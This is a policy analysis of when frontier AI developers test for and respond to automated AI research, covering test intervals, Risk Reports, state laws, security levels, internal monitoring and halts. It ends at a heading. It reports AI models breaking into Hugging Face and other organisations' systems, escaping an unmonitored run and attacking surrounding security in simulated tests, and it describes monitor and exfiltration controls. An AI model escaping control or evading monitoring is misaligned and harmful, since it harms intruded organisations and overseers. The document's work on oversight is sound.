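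Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training after a warning unless the next level of security was ready. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also thought more dangerous models might need more frequent tests, for example at every doubling of effective compute.

Developers have to turn a buffer into a test score, which is harder than defining it. For autonomous replication, Anthropic proposed tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic chose 50% to provide the buffer, but a developer would have to predict how scores rise as models grow to know whether this amounts to a sixfold margin.

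### The missed deadline

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had used the extra time to get better performance out of the models, which made the results more reliable. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without these, a test can underestimate what a model can do.

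Anthropic also had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0 of the policy, from the same month, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explains in the change log that the three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Instead of using a fixed buffer, the company would informally estimate how much the results might improve with further training and research.

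Three days make little difference, but the longer interval between tests matters more. At double the baseline pace, effective compute would grow 3-fold in three months and 9-fold in six. If Anthropic had built the sixfold buffer it originally promised, growth between quarterly tests would have stayed within it at that pace, but growth between half-yearly tests would not. At five times the baseline pace, effective compute would grow about 16-fold in three months, so even quarterly tests would have been too infrequent.

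Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still required a test before six months had passed if effective compute increased fourfold, and the officer responsible for the policy could order one at any time. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. But the calendar interval had doubled to six months for gains that Anthropic could measure only in months.

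### Risk Reports and the 30-day rule

Anthropic's current policy sets deadlines for reports but no fixed interval for tests. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this gap in July 2026 so that staff could write a more thorough report without adding last-minute changes. System cards are separate documents published with each new model.

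Anthropic took the full 30 days to publish its August 2026 report. The report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after 15 July, as the LessWrong forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026) points out.

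The previous report had appeared about six months earlier, in February. METR's review of that report covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic published a separate analysis of Mythos Preview's risks on 7 April, which filled part of this gap.

The policy requires such an extra analysis in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from automated research or misalignment that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. In the second case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

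The company compares a model with those it has already analysed, so a series of small improvements can eventually add up to a significant one. But the 30 days start when the company determines that a model is significantly riskier than the last one, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. A model could do research for months before then.

### How much progress fits between checks

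If the pace of progress is *p* times the baseline, an interval of *t* months contains *p* × *t* months of baseline progress.

| Interval | At the baseline pace | At double the pace | At five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |

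Six months therefore bring a year of baseline progress at the pace in Anthropic's threshold, and two and a half years at the pace in OpenAI's Critical level. The seven-month row shows the longest a change inside Anthropic could go without appearing in a regular Risk Report. If staff start using a model the day after one report's coverage date, that report can appear 30 days later without covering it, and the next can appear six months after that.

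These figures assume a constant pace. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace rises during the interval, so more of the progress comes in the last few weeks before the check. At five times the baseline pace, even the 30-day limit for an internal model would allow five months of baseline progress.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical schedules. In its beta framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. On the 9-fold baseline, effective compute doubles in 3.8 months and grows sixfold in 9.8 months, so OpenAI's compute threshold would have triggered tests about two and a half times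 as often as Google DeepMind's.

| Developer | Earlier schedule | Later schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4-fold increase and every 3 months (2023); every 4-fold increase or 6 months (October 2024 to February 2026) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier |
| OpenAI | Every 2-fold increase or major breakthrough (2023) | When a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover (2025) |
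| Google DeepMind | Every 6-fold increase and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests, with alert thresholds to cover the time until the next one (2025) |

None of the later schedules has a compute factor. OpenAI's also has no fixed interval, but it covers significant AI agents used only by employees if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve as a safety buffer, but the framework does not specify how large the buffer should be or how often "regular" tests should happen. If progress sped up between tests, an alert threshold set for the old pace would be too close to the dangerous level.

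The change can let a company act sooner, because it tests whenever a model looks unusually capable instead of waiting for a set date or a set increase in compute. But the company has to notice the unusual capability first, and outsiders can no longer check whether it tested on time. Anthropic's three-day delay was embarrassing only because the company had promised a specific number of days.

### Why tests at release come too late

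Many safety tests take place shortly before a company releases a model. This timing suits threats from customers, such as someone asking for help with a weapon, because customers cannot use the model before its release. But a software-only loop would run on internally deployed models. If employees use a model for four months before its release, and progress during that time runs at double the baseline pace, the company makes eight months of baseline progress before the release tests.

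Some of these models are never released to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, which the company described as one of many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. But its staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and agentic work. A policy that required tests only at release would not require any test of Model 2.

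A general measure of capability might not single out Model 2 either. Mowshowitz says it is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal tasks and did not work on some of the general skills that the index measures. If he is right, companies should choose which internal models to examine by how useful they are for research.

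Anthropic reviews models before and after employees start using them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on an alignment assessment before internal deployment, which covers how the model behaves and whether it might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant deployment decisions. In each Risk Report, the company must explain how it decided to deploy in-scope internal models since the previous report and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable. This requirement applied to the August report, which covered Model 2.

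The assessment before deployment comes at the right time, but a well-behaved model can still speed up research. The Risk Report's retrospective review can cover acceleration, but by then the model may have been in use for months. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees use a model, but this has the same limitation as the pre-deployment assessment unless it also estimates the effect on the pace of research. For an AI research trigger, the company would need that estimate before wide internal use, and another soon afterwards, when it has data on what the model does in practice.

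### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

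These developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing. This gives the office some information about internal models, and the default interval is as short as Anthropic's original one. But developers only have to summarise the assessments they have made, and the public does not see the summaries.

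The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also too narrow for an AI research trigger. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through causes such as help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A doubling in the pace of AI research does not count by itself, so a company would have nothing to report until it connected the doubling to one of those outcomes.

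New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including on internal use, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Faster reporting helps when something has visibly gone wrong, but research can speed up without any visible incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider. Under the code, companies should run light tests throughout a model's life, at points they set by time, training computation or stage of development. A full report is due by the time the model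 goes on the market, and companies must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

Of the three, the code comes closest to the schedule an AI research trigger needs. Its main weakness is that the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. The Act's introductory text excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a research model like Model 2 falls outside the rules, even though its work may shape every model the company later sells.

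### Thorough tests or constant monitoring

The best argument for long intervals between tests is that a rushed test can be worse than a late one. If staff do not have time to draw out a model's full capabilities, they may wrongly conclude that it is safe, and the company will rely on that result until the next test. Outside review also takes time. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, so if reports were monthly, each review would barely end before the next one began.

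But long intervals let problems go unnoticed. In 2026, Anthropic looked through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest, in April, had gone undetected for roughly three months (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found the incidents only after events at OpenAI had prompted a review. The Next Web describes another case, in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February Risk Report came out during that time.

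Both cases show that a company can have the evidence in its own records for months without anyone looking at it, although neither involved a missed acceleration and more frequent Risk Reports might not have caught either. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise already have data on automated research, because they record what their agents do. They could check each week how much of the research AI leads, how many experiments it runs and how often people have to step in.

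More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, a company that checks quarterly has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁴). The chance rises to 46% with monthly checks and 93% with weekly checks. If every alarm halted research, employees would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms.

Anthropic's 2023 policy sensibly let staff run a quick test first and move on to harder ones only if the model did well. If a company applied this approach to automated research, a jump in the weekly figures would lead to a thorough investigation within days, and only that investigation could lead to a halt. The company would still need people ready to investigate at short notice and a rule for what its models may do in the meantime.

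## How long the required safeguards take

Such a rule may have to stay in force for a long time, because building protections usually takes longer than detecting a speed-up. For automated research, Anthropic's policy calls for security against state-backed theft of models, close monitoring of AI development inside the company, and a reasoned case that the models have no dangerous goals. A company that already has a monitoring system can extend it within weeks. The recommended security probably takes years to build, and the case about dangerous goals depends on research that nobody can predict the end date of.

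### The ASL-3 precedent

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, 20 months after promising them in the first version of its policy, dated 19 September 2023. The protections are meant to keep people with basic technical training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to keep most attackers from stealing the model. Separate AI filters, called classifiers, screen conversations for weapons-related content, and the company rewards outsiders who find ways around them.

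Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company limits how fast data can leave its network to make model weights harder to steal. The limits work because the weights are so large. If they take up two terabytes, a thief who can send out a gigabit per second needs about four and a half hours to copy them. At a hundredth of that rate, the copying takes more than 18 days, which gives the company time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

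A company in a hurry could probably do the same work in less than 20 months. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the standard in place before any model required it, because it expected that models in the near future might. For much of that time, it had no urgent need to finish.

The work was not finished at activation. Anthropic was still improving the security controls in May 2025, and its weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, 31 months after the original promise. The ASL-3 standard also requires much less security than Anthropic recommends for automated research.

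### Anthropic's current schedule

Anthropic publishes target dates for its next protections in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and records completed, changed and abandoned goals in *Previous goals* (2026). The table shows the goals most relevant to automated research as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Original target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and feasibility study for a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Finished on 30 September, after a change of target |
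| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Finished on time |
| Systematic checks of training data and model behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| A "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with added goals for data centres |

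Anthropic grades itself on these goals, so the results are not independent evidence, but the record is still useful because it includes delays. Anthropic postponed the study of a secure research environment by four and a half months to put the same resources into the broader security improvements, so even a rich company could not pursue both at full speed.

In the Roadmap, Anthropic also thought it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. The largest security goal is due in July 2027, which could be months too late by the company's own dates. When Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, the deadlines for both monitoring and security had not yet passed.

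### Security against state-backed theft

The recommended level, SL4, comes from a study in which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts in AI, information security and insider threats. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking groups, which are the kind of attack that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. Only the next level, SL5, is meant to stop those countries' few top-priority operations.

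SL4 includes every measure from the three levels below it. The developer also keeps the weights on isolated storage, and hardware limits how quickly data can leave. Confidential computing protects the weights while chips are using them. The developer needs four independent layers of security, in case an attacker knows of flaws the defenders haven't found. It also tests employees' integrity, vets investors and bans unauthorised devices.

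Some of this is ordinary software work, but RAND warns that SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up, because general-purpose hardware is no longer trustworthy enough for the most critical points. Confidential computing was not ready for production use when RAND published the study in mid-2024. The experts also disagreed about what SL4 should include. Some thought hardware limits on output were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they would not work and would seriously hinder legitimate use.

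RAND gives only rough estimates of the time needed. It judged that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority, but these are first steps that fall well short of full SL4. For the higher levels, it says some efforts "may require years". It describes "a few years" as a short time in which to climb several levels, and advises companies in that position to start on the slowest measures of the higher levels before finishing the lower ones.

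The time also depends on the security level a company starts from. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting some SL4 work. This is one person's guess, since companies do not publish their levels. If it is roughly right, a developer that starts on SL4 only after its trigger fires will probably need more than a year, and possibly several.

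Anthropic's study of a secure research environment supports the longer estimates. By October, the company was running real work in prototypes with extreme security to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had also listed the controls it needs and begun to introduce them, but had not focused on the matching physical security. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". RAND requires complete network isolation only at SL5, so this doubt does not rule out SL4 in that time. In October, Anthropic said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

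Planning for SL5 is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, covers secure buildings, staff vetting and hardware supply chains. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, wants a national effort to reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he warns that AI will also make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. The standard a company needs may therefore rise while the company is still working to meet it. In tests of its cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's model Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, and attackers with similar models could find such flaws too.

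Even SL4 would leave a gap that matters for a software-only loop, because RAND designed its levels to protect weights. Automated research also produces better algorithms, which could be stolen even if the weights stayed secure. Algorithms take up far less space than weights, so limits on network traffic do little to stop someone from leaking a page of instructions, and an engineer can memorize a model's basic design. RAND warns in a separate report that theft of such knowledge could compress years of AI progress.

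### Monitoring inside the company

Anthropic plans to keep central logs and have an AI search them, which it calls "eyes on everything". This requires no new buildings, so it should be much faster to put in place than SL4. The hard part is covering every system, including those nobody thought were dangerous.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company had monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

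OpenAI then immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, safer way of running code fairly soon, and reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. It used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

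OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, three weeks after the finding about Astra, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was still delaying some smaller experimental runs.

Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

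OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for monitored inference (running models). Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high unless the company monitors everything it runs. If half of a company's computing power went to monitored inference, the overhead would be about 10% of the total. With Kwa's exponent of 0.45 for research computing power, a 10% cut would slow research by about 5%, a small slowdown for a company that is not in a close race.

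Staffing may be a tighter limit. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, about as many as Anthropic had on its busiest internal platform, and each agent causes a serious false alarm once every 1,000 hours. That produces 30 alarms an hour. If each takes half an hour to investigate, about 15 investigations are in progress at any moment. Assigning one person to each, day and night, takes about 63 people working 40-hour weeks. The false-alarm rate is invented, but the number of investigators a company needs rises in proportion to the number of agents unless the alarms become more accurate.

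OpenAI's measures show that a company willing to interrupt its own work can improve monitoring and isolation within weeks, but not that it can reach SL4 that quickly. Many of the jobs involving Astra were still paused on 18 August because OpenAI had not finished moving them to the stricter environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. OpenAI was responding to a cybersecurity threshold and a security incident, not to its trigger for self-improvement. A break-in at another company is much harder to dispute than a change in the slope of a capabilities index, so the decision to pause may take longer when the only evidence is faster research.

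### A case that models have no dangerous goals

Monitoring can catch a model doing something harmful. Anthropic also recommends making a strong argument that models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument can combine evidence that a company's models cannot sabotage its work unnoticed, that the company restricts and reviews what they do, and that they show no tendency to deceive people.

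For weaker models, a company can rely mainly on evidence about what the model can do, since a model that cannot carry out complex sabotage is fairly safe whatever its goals. But a model that can automate research and design its successors could probably also interfere with them, so the company has to rely more on evidence about the model's intentions, which current methods are worst at providing.

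Individual tests do not take long to build. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI placed models in a simulated version of the task and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had these results by 1 September, within two months of the incident. The results are good evidence about a type of failure the company had already seen, but a convincing case also has to cover failures nobody has thought of, in models that may recognise when they are being tested.

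Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to schedule these safeguards. In February 2026, it set a goal of regular behaviour assessments, checks on training data and tests of its auditing methods. It now assesses its models against the values it has published for them, and uses evidence from their internal workings. But it tested its safety arguments less thoroughly than planned. Its check of a sample of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the check routinely. In October, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

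An assessment can also be finished after the model has started work. Anthropic warned in the original goal that applying its newest methods to a frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. For new internal models, the officer responsible for the policy "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is complete. If such a model can accelerate research, the feedback loop could begin while the company is still checking whether the model is safe.

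Outside review adds more time. Anthropic's external reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and that period can start up to a week after the board receives it, so the review can end up to 37 days after the company has finished its own analysis. Anthropic must first find reviewers who are expert, candid and free of financial ties to it, and it notes that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of work.

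### How much AI can speed up safety work

If AI accelerates the research that makes a model dangerous, it may also accelerate the work of making the model safe. Anthropic's progress on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, is good evidence for this. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of red-teaming its systems better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027, but it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

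The company gave its automated system the same eight questions about biological weapons that it had given to the outsiders, and tested it against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months, so it was 14 to 28 times as fast as a four-week bounty.

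AI has also done well on a more open-ended safety problem. The policy research group IFP describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested hypotheses about an unsolved question in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar time, five to seven days.

A computer can grade the results of both tasks, so AI can try thousands of ideas. An attack on a filter either gets through or does not, and the research project measured improvement on a defined problem. An argument that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to grade, because the model might behave well for the wrong reasons. If that model or a closely related one helped write the argument, people would also have to check whether it had tampered with the evidence. Checking these arguments could become slower as models become more capable.

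Other work depends on the physical world or on people outside the company. AI can help design a secure data centre, but builders still have to construct it and suppliers have to deliver the hardware. AI can draft job advertisements, but the company has to find security staff with experience of foreign intelligence agencies, and someone has to vet them. A reviewer can use AI to read a report faster but may still want several weeks to think about it.

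Amdahl's law applies here as it does to research. Suppose a safeguard normally takes twelve months, and AI makes part of the work ten times as fast but cannot shorten the rest. If the steps happen one after another, the project takes

> 12 × (h + (1 − h)/10) months

where *h* is the share of the original time that AI cannot shorten. The last two columns show how much AI progress, measured in months at the baseline pace, happens before the safeguard is ready.

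| Share AI cannot shorten | Length of project | AI progress at double pace | AI progress at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 months | 4.6 months | 11 months |
| 25% | 3.9 months | 7.8 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 13 months | 33 months |

Without any acceleration, the safeguard would have been ready after twelve months of AI progress. If AI cannot speed up half the work, the company finishes much sooner by the calendar but still falls behind AI progress, even if that progress is only twice as fast as the baseline. More generally, a safeguard can keep up with progress at *p* times the baseline only if the share of the work that AI cannot speed up is below 1/*p*. That share must be under half at the doubled pace in Anthropic's trigger, and under a fifth at the fivefold pace in OpenAI's.

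A company can finish a safeguard sooner by working on several parts at once. But if the safeguard needs a secure building that takes six months to construct, it will take at least six months, however quickly AI writes the software. This is a good reason to start construction and hiring long before the trigger fires and, if something has to wait, to delay the software.

Software protections such as filters, monitoring and automated attacks on a company's own defences could keep pace with faster research if the company gives them enough computing power. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, and it moved safety and alignment jobs to its new environments first. The same AI agents could also help make models more capable, so the benefit depends on how the company uses them.

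### What a halt changes

If a company stops its research as soon as it declares the trigger met, its own AI doesn't advance while the protections are put in place, whether that takes two months or two years. Only detecting that the trigger has been met and deciding to declare it have to be fast.

A halt can stop a software-only feedback loop only if it covers the research itself, because existing models could otherwise keep looking for better algorithms. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to one kind of training, and smaller-scale work continued afterwards under stricter controls. That was a reasonable response to a danger from models with internet access, but it would not stop a software-only loop.

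A company could even store up progress this way. Suppose it stops training large models for a year but continues its research, and in that time its algorithms become three times as efficient and its computing power triples. Its first large training run after the pause can then use nine times as much effective compute as the last one before it. The company has only postponed a year of progress, and may have to deal with it all at once. To stop its own progress toward a feedback loop, it would have to stop using AI to improve AI, even in small experiments.

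A halt also leaves the existing model in place. If that model can already automate much of AI research, a government that steals it could continue the loop elsewhere. The company therefore still needs strong security quickly.

Competitors are the larger difficulty. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, and the rival continues at the baseline pace. A two-week halt uses up a sixth of the lead, while a twelve-month halt to reach SL4 leaves the company nine months behind. If the rival instead moves at double the baseline pace, it catches up after six weeks and is 21 months of baseline progress ahead by the end of the year. By then, the halted company has SL4 protection for a model that is no longer the most dangerous one.

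Competitors did not join OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. A company can sustain a pause alone for a few weeks, but the most important protections for automated research take far longer to put in place.

Starting early would shorten the halt, because a company that had already built its secure facilities and hired its staff might need only weeks to move its work across, as OpenAI did with part of its research. IFP also suggests that, once research passes an agreed danger threshold, companies move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or useful applications of existing AI. This would slow the loop and speed up the safeguards, while still leaving companies with products to sell.

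A long halt would work only if rivals stopped too and each could check that the others had. IFP recommends that American government bodies and industry develop the technology for such checks and build a data centre to demonstrate it. Anthropic has given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. A coordinated halt would therefore also take time to prepare, and most of that work had yet to begin in November 2026.

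## Whether the warning interval is long enough

Some protections for automated research take a few weeks to put in place and others take years, so a company needs to know how much time it will have once a trigger's condition is met. Nobody can measure that time in advance, but a simple example gives a rough idea of it.

### An illustrative timeline

Suppose AI takes over 5 percentage points of a company's original research work every month, going from none of it to all of it in 20 months. This assumed speed is not far from the little evidence available. On Anthropic's own ratings, the share of research that Claude led rose by about 25 points in the six months to August 2026, or roughly 4 points a month. The comparison is loose, because a task that Claude leads still takes up some of a person's time.

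Under the rule for partial automation, research productivity at most doubles once AI does 50% of the work, 10 months before it does all of it. Software progress speeds up less than productivity does, so with λ = 0.6 its pace doubles only at about 68% automation, 6.3 months before full automation.

| Condition | Share of work automated | Time left at 5 points a month | Time left at 2 points a month |
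|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity doubles | 50% | 10 months | 25 months |
| Software progress doubles | 68% | 6.3 months | 15.8 months |
| Overall progress doubles, with hardware growing as before | 84% | 3.2 months | 8 months |
| Software progress reaches five times its old pace | 93% | 1.4 months | 3.4 months |

Suppose the company sets its trigger at doubled software progress and watches the slope of a capabilities index. It needs about six months to notice the doubling. If it takes another month to report the result and decide what to do, the total is seven months. AI takes over all the research 6.3 months after the doubling, so the company decides to build its safeguards about three weeks too late.

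A leading indicator, such as the share of work automated, might take only a month to measure. If reporting and the decision take another month, 4.3 months remain for safeguards. This is enough time to extend a monitoring system but not to reach SL4. The company also has to trust the formula, because it is acting on the share of tasks automated without having seen the pace double.

If automation advances by only 2 points a month, the slope test leaves 8.8 months and the leading indicator 13.8.

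Anthropic's threshold applies to overall progress, which doubles later than software progress if hardware keeps growing at its past rate. At 5 points a month, a company would make its decision 3.8 months after full automation if it used the slope test, or 1.2 months before full automation if it used the leading indicator.

### Which assumptions matter

The speed of automation affects the result most, because the warning interval is the share of work left to people divided by that speed. For doubled software progress, the slope test leaves time for safeguards only if automation advances less than about 4.5 percentage points a month.

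The length of the warning also depends a good deal on the exponent λ. If automation advances 5 percentage points a month and λ is 0.8, software progress doubles when people still do 42% of the work, 8.4 months before full automation. If λ is 0.4, it doubles when they do 18%, with 3.5 months to go. But a low λ also weakens the feedback loop, so the company would get less warning of a less dangerous event. With β = 0.4, for example, a λ of 0.4 gives r = 1, at which software progress stays steady after full automation.

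Automation is unlikely to advance at a constant speed. Better AI can automate more tasks, which would shorten the interval. But the last tasks may be the hardest, such as deciding which research directions are worth a year's work. If the last 20 points take twice as long, the interval grows from 6.3 months to 10.3, and the slope test leaves 3.3 months for safeguards.

The six-month delay for the slope test comes from an example in which the pace doubled overnight. In this timeline the pace has been climbing for a while, so the average over the previous six months reaches double only 2.6 months after the true pace does. If the final training run adds another three months, the delay is 5.6 months, close to the six used here.

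Full automation is also a somewhat arbitrary endpoint. Progress could become self-sustaining while people still do some of the research, which would leave the company less time than the table shows. If experiments need more hardware, full automation might bring only a modest further speed-up, and it would matter less if safeguards came late.

### A sudden jump

Now suppose that AI does 60% of the research when the company finishes a much better model, which raises the share to 90% as soon as staff start using it. Software progress goes from 1.7 times its old pace to 4 times, which takes it past the doubling. Automating the remaining 10% then takes two months. Measuring the leading indicator takes one of those months and deciding takes the other, which leaves no time for safeguards.

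In this case the company can gain time only by testing the model before most researchers have access to it. The warning interval has not started while the model is waiting for approval, so a careful test slows the company somewhat without shortening the interval.

### Is OpenAI's Critical level too late?

OpenAI requires a halt only at its Critical level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this trigger would fire only after about three years' worth of progress. The level's lagging indicator requires progress at five times the old pace for "several months", which the post takes to mean six. Six months at that pace is two and a half years' worth of progress, somewhat less than the post's three.

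But the post assumes that the pace jumps straight to fivefold. If the pace rises gradually, OpenAI makes further progress along the way. In the timeline, going from double to fivefold takes 4.9 months at 5 points a month, and produces as much software progress as about 14 months at the old pace. Counted from the doubling, the total is about 44 months' worth of progress, so three years is not an exaggeration.

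The timing looks poor even if "several" months means only three. Software progress reaches a fivefold pace 1.4 months before full automation. If that pace must last three months, the condition is met 1.6 months after full automation. At 2 points a month, it is met about two weeks before full automation.

OpenAI could still halt when the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, appears, if it recognised quickly that it had reached that point and was willing to stop. The post dismisses this indicator, arguing that AI that already does research better than the best people comes too late to act on. That is true of building safeguards, but a halt takes much less time.

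The post also objects that nobody can measure either condition. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or a superhuman research agent, and it does not specify how to compare one release with another. These are real faults, and they would make it easier for the company to argue that it had not reached the level.

The post overstates the risk, however, that a fivefold acceleration would be lost in measurement error. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of progress in pretraining algorithms, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, but that range describes uncertainty about the absolute pace. A company comparing its own models on one index needs to measure only the change in pace, and large changes are easier to detect. In the slope example, a rise from 15 to 75 points a year would be about 3.5 standard errors after two months. The Critical level comes late because OpenAI set it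 high and requires the pace to be sustained.

OpenAI can decide whether it has reached the level without anyone outside the company agreeing. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluator, while biology and cybersecurity each had at least two. The post recommends that independent bodies make these decisions. That would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but a review as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would take up 40% of a 6.3-month interval, so the reviewers would need access before the trigger's condition is met. As a more measurable alternative, the post proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. However, METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

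OpenAI can answer that its High level is the early warning. If a capable assistant for every researcher roughly doubles research labour, High comes about 10 months before full automation in the timeline. But the only safeguard specific to High is better security, which is a weak response, and OpenAI reserves its strong response for a late trigger. It could correct this by adding an intermediate level in the rewrite it announced in August.

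### Is a doubling early enough?

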